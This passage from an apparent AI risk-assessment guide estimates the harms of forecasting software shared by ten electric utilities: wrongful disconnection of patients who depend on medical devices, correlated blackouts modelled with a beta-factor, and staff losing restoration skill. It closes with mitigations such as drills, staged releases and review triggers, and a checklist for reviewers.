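The 1% chance of a blackout is a guess, because no utility has long experience with such a system. It excludes software errors that don't cause a blackout. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, traced the Iberian blackout to many interacting factors, including gaps in voltage control and the disconnection of generators. A bad command from the software would probably also have to coincide with other failures to black out a whole utility.

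### Filling in the coverage table

The columns measure the delay between cause and harm, so a blackout in year 14 belongs in the first column if the bad order came only minutes or hours before.

| Scale of impact | Within a year of use | After one to five years | After more than five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | **A patient's breathing machine loses power** | A patient moves into a care home because the supply is unreliable | No separate harm found |
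| Group | Poorer districts lose power more often | Shops leave those districts | The districts decline |
| Organisation | A utility pays for repairs and emergency power | The vendor raises its price because leaving is difficult | The utility has no forecasters of its own |
| Society | **A blackout hits one utility or all ten** | Staff take a little longer to restore power | **Staff take twice as long, and no utility can manage without the vendor** |
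| World and its ecosystems | No plausible harm | No plausible harm | No plausible harm |

The three harms in bold get a full estimate, and the others get a brief look. The group row still needs a regular check. Dean and Asmussen found that roughly 7% of US households with medical devices have almost no backup when the power fails, and that these households are mostly low-income urban renters. The utility should compare how often the software disconnects each district, since an order that looks sensible on its own may be the fifth that year for the same streets.

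### Wrongly disconnected patients

Estimates of how many people depend on powered medical devices vary with the definition. The Berlin paper cites a US figure of 218 per 100,000 people, and a 2012 German survey in which 1.4% of households said they relied on a life-critical device that runs on mains electricity. *HHS emPOWER Program* (Finne, 2025) reports more than 4.5 million such people on Medicare, the US public insurance for older and disabled people. That is about 1.3% of the US population, but it includes people who rely on certain care services at home. For one utility, the first US figure gives about 2,200 people, the German survey about 5,600 homes, and the Medicare figure about 13,000 people.

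The assessment uses the middle figure. It assumes each utility has a 20% chance each year of a mistaken order that cuts off 20,000 homes for two hours. About 280 of those homes would have a life-critical device. In the German survey, 32% of the devices had backup power, which would leave about 190 homes without any. The 32% is rough because only about 28 of the 2,000 households surveyed (1.4%) had such a device.

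Measured in money, this harm looks very small. Larsen and colleagues at Berkeley Lab estimate that a two-hour outage costs a household $10.91 on average. At that rate, the whole mistake costs about $218,000, and the 280 homes account for about $3,000 of it.

The risk to the most exposed person looks very different. One home in 20 is in the area that loses power, so a given home has a 1% chance of a wrongful disconnection each year. If two hours without power would kill one in 100 patients with no backup, each of them has a one-in-10,000 chance of dying this way each year, which is Britain's limit for a member of the public. If it would kill one in 1,000, the risk is within the limit, but the utility should still reduce it.

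Research doesn't settle which is closer. *The association between power outages and cardiovascular and respiratory hospitalizations* found more hospital admissions among older Americans after outages of even one hour, and no threshold below which outages appeared harmless. But admission rates after outages were lower in counties where more people used medical devices, which the researchers had not expected.

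Making the software skip every home on the utility's list of patients would protect only those listed, and such lists can be badly incomplete. Finne reports that in a 2013 pilot in New Orleans, insurance claims identified 611 people with oxygen equipment or ventilators, eight of whom were on the electricity company's list. In *Power Outage Preparedness and Concern among Vulnerable New York City Residents*, 40% of respondents with a device user at home said that person was registered with a utility.

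The insurance claims in New Orleans were 93% accurate about who had the equipment. A health department could use such claims to tell the utility how many patients are on each circuit without revealing their names. The utility could then disconnect the circuits that serve patients last.

### One blackout, and ten at once

A blackout at one utility costs

1.5 GW × 12 hours × $10,000 per MWh = 18,000 MWh × $10,000 = $180 million

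This assumes that all the demand stays off for the full 12 hours. Power usually returns in stages, so the real loss would be somewhat smaller. With a 1% yearly chance at each of ten utilities, the expected loss is

10 × 0.01 × $180 million = $18 million a year

This average is the same whether the utilities fail separately or together. To tell the two apart, an assessor can borrow the *beta-factor model*, a simple tool that nuclear engineers use for common-cause failures, such as two backup pumps of the same design failing on the same day. It takes each unit's chance of failure, λ, and assumes that a fraction β of those failures strikes all the units together:

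- Chance that a given unit fails alone: (1 − β)λ
- Chance that all units fail together: βλ

If β is 10%, each utility has a 0.9% chance per year of a blackout of its own, and there is a 0.1% chance per year that all ten have a blackout at once.

| | No shared failures (β = 0) | β = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Blackouts at a single utility | One every 10 years | One every 11 years |
| Blackout at all ten together | Practically never | 0.1% a year, or about 1.5% over 15 years |
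| Largest loss from one failure | $180 million | $1.8 billion |
| Expected loss per year | $18 million | $16.2 million + $1.8 million = $18 million |

These two situations look the same in an assessment that includes only the last row, although one of them includes a disaster ten times as large. An F–N curve would show the difference. The $1.8 billion is above the $1 billion threshold in California's SB 53, though that law counts only property damage and does not apply to narrow systems.

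The deaths are harder to estimate. Officials attributed eight deaths to the Iberian blackout, seven of them in Spain. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) compared deaths with the number expected from earlier years and found about 167 extra deaths in Spain on the day of the blackout and the next two days (95% interval 28 to 300). It found no clear increase in Portugal, or in Spain over the whole week, possibly because some very frail people died only a few days earlier than they would have anyway. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) had earlier estimated 147 extra deaths in Spain, with an interval that includes zero.

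Mainland Spain has about 45 million people. At the same death rate, about 37 of the ten utilities' 10 million people would die, with a range of 6 to 67. The weather in Spain was mild that day, and a blackout in a freezing week could kill many more.

Ten blackouts at once could also be worse than ten separate ones. A utility can often restart its grid with power from a neighbour, but in this case the neighbours would have no power either. If this lengthened the blackout from 12 to 18 hours, the joint loss would be $2.7 billion, but the expected yearly loss would rise only from $18 million to $18.9 million.

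Choosing β is mostly a matter of judgement. Engineers often use values between 1% and 10% for hardware, depending on how much the units share in design, installation, maintenance and surroundings. The value for software could be well above that range, because every copy contains the same flaw and one cold front can trigger it everywhere. The model is also crude because it allows only one failure or ten. It doesn't cover a faulty update that reaches four utilities before the vendor stops it, for example. More detailed models estimate such partial failures separately.

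### What lost skill adds

Suppose restoration takes 12 hours in the first year, lengthens steadily as staff lose practice, and reaches 24 hours in year ten:

| | First year | Year ten |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from a blackout at one utility | $180 million | $360 million |
| Loss from a blackout at all ten | $1.8 billion | $3.6 billion |
| Expected loss per year | $18 million | $36 million |

If restoration then stays at 24 hours, the expected loss over the 15 years is $450 million instead of $270 million. An assessor who used the first-year figures throughout would underestimate the loss by two-fifths. The doubling is an assumption, because the best study of lost skill followed doctors for only a few months. Lost skill could also make blackouts more frequent, because staff who no longer forecast demand themselves are less likely to notice a bad order.

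A blackout twice as long may not cost twice as much. In the figures from Larsen and Berkeley Lab colleagues, a 24-hour outage costs a business only 1.8 times as much as an eight-hour one, while in the Texas survey a 16-hour outage costs 2.6 times as much. Assuming that the cost doubles is a reasonable compromise, but neither source was designed for a blackout across ten utilities. Berkeley Lab intends its calculator for local outages of up to 24 hours. Most households in its survey said they would temporarily move elsewhere in a longer outage, which is much harder when the whole region has lost power.

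Dependence on the vendor would make a long blackout more likely. If staff can no longer restore power without the vendor's help, ten utilities will call the same support desk at once, much as San Francisco's stranded taxis all sent requests for help at the same time.

### Which inputs matter most

The next table varies the two least certain inputs, with restoration time fixed at 12 hours. The last three columns give the chance over 15 years that all ten utilities black out at the same time.

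| Yearly chance at each utility (λ) | Expected loss per year | β = 1% | β = 10% | β = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $3.6 million | 0.03% | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| 1% | $18 million | 0.15% | 1.5% | 7.2% |
| 5% | $90 million | 0.75% | 7.2% | 32% |

The failure rate affects both the expected loss and the chance of a joint blackout, while β affects only the chance of a joint blackout. Suppose the vendor moves all ten utilities onto one new cloud platform. Each utility's failure rate falls from 1% to 0.2%, but β rises from 10% to 50% because the utilities now share much more. The expected loss falls by 80% and the vendor can truthfully advertise a fivefold improvement in reliability, but the chance of a joint blackout remains 1.5%.

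The cost per MWh matters less than β for deciding what to investigate. Tripling the cost would triple every loss but leave every probability unchanged, and the current estimate is enough to show that a blackout across ten utilities would be very bad. The plausible values of β differ by a factor of 50, so the assessor would do better to spend the next week listing what the ten utilities share.

### The decisions that follow

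*Manual drills* are the easiest measure to justify. Lost skill adds $180 million to the expected loss over 15 years, or $1.2 million a year for each utility. A drill programme that prevented a quarter of the slowdown would be worth up to $300,000 a year to each utility. Because a full live drill would black out a million people, staff would practise restoring the whole grid on a simulator and one small district in a live outage, with notice to residents and backup power for patients.

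If five utilities switch to *a second vendor* whose product has the same failure rate and the same β, the largest joint loss falls to $900 million. But either product can now fail, so the chance of a joint blackout doubles to about 3% over 15 years, and the expected loss stays at $18 million. The change is still worth making if the region can cope with blackouts at five utilities but not ten, especially if neighbours use different products and can help each other restart. It also gives every utility an alternative if its vendor fails or raises its price.

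*Staged release* means that the vendor updates one utility first, waits, and then updates the others in groups. Suppose half of the shared failures come from updates and staging catches 80% of those at the first utility. Then β falls from 10% to 6%, and the chance of a joint blackout over 15 years falls from 1.5% to 0.9%. The expected loss falls only from $18 million to about $17.4 million, so a manager who looked only at the average might reject staged release. The wait has to include demanding weather, because two quiet weeks in May reveal little about how an update will behave on a January evening.

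*Review triggers* reopen the assessment before its yearly date:

| What staff observe | Response |
|---|---|
| Restoration in the drill takes 25% longer than in the first year | Retrain staff and recalculate the losses |
| Two utilities get the same large forecast error on the same day | Treat it as a near miss and raise β |
| The vendor changes its cloud service, weather data or underlying model | List the shared components again |
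| A mistaken order cuts off a patient who was on no list | Require human approval for orders on that circuit until the list is fixed |

The regional grid operator or the regulator should also be responsible for estimating the loss from a joint blackout, and should have the power to require staged releases from the vendor. Each of the ten utilities assesses only its own 1% chance of losing $180 million, so none of their assessments includes the combined loss of $1.8 billion.

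### Mistakes a reviewer should look for

1. *An average on its own.* Ask for the largest loss from a single failure and its chance over the whole time window.
2. *A β applied to the wrong total.* It is a share of one utility's failures. Taking 10% of all the blackouts in the region instead would make the joint blackout look about ten times too likely.
3. *A clean record offered as proof.* Even with β at 50%, there is a 97.5% chance of getting through five years without a joint blackout, so five good years say almost nothing about β.
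4. *Errors confused with blackouts.* If the 1% came from the vendor's count of bad forecasts, it is probably too high. If it came from past blackouts under human control, it may not apply to the software at all.
5. *A restoration time that never changes.* Ask for the date and result of the last drill, and check whether the people who took part still work there.
6. *Patients counted from the utility's own list.* Compare the list with insurance or hospital records.
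7. *Only official deaths.* The first count after a blackout will leave out people who died because an ambulance came late or a care visit didn't happen.
8. *Two vendors that share a weak point.* If both products use the same weather service, the region may have paid for a second vendor and still have a single point of failure.
9. *The same safeguard credited twice.* If the 1% already assumes that an operator will catch most bad orders, the assessor cannot reduce it again for human oversight.
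10. *Numbers more exact than their inputs.* Ask which input would change the decision if it were wrong by a factor of five, and what anyone has done to check it.
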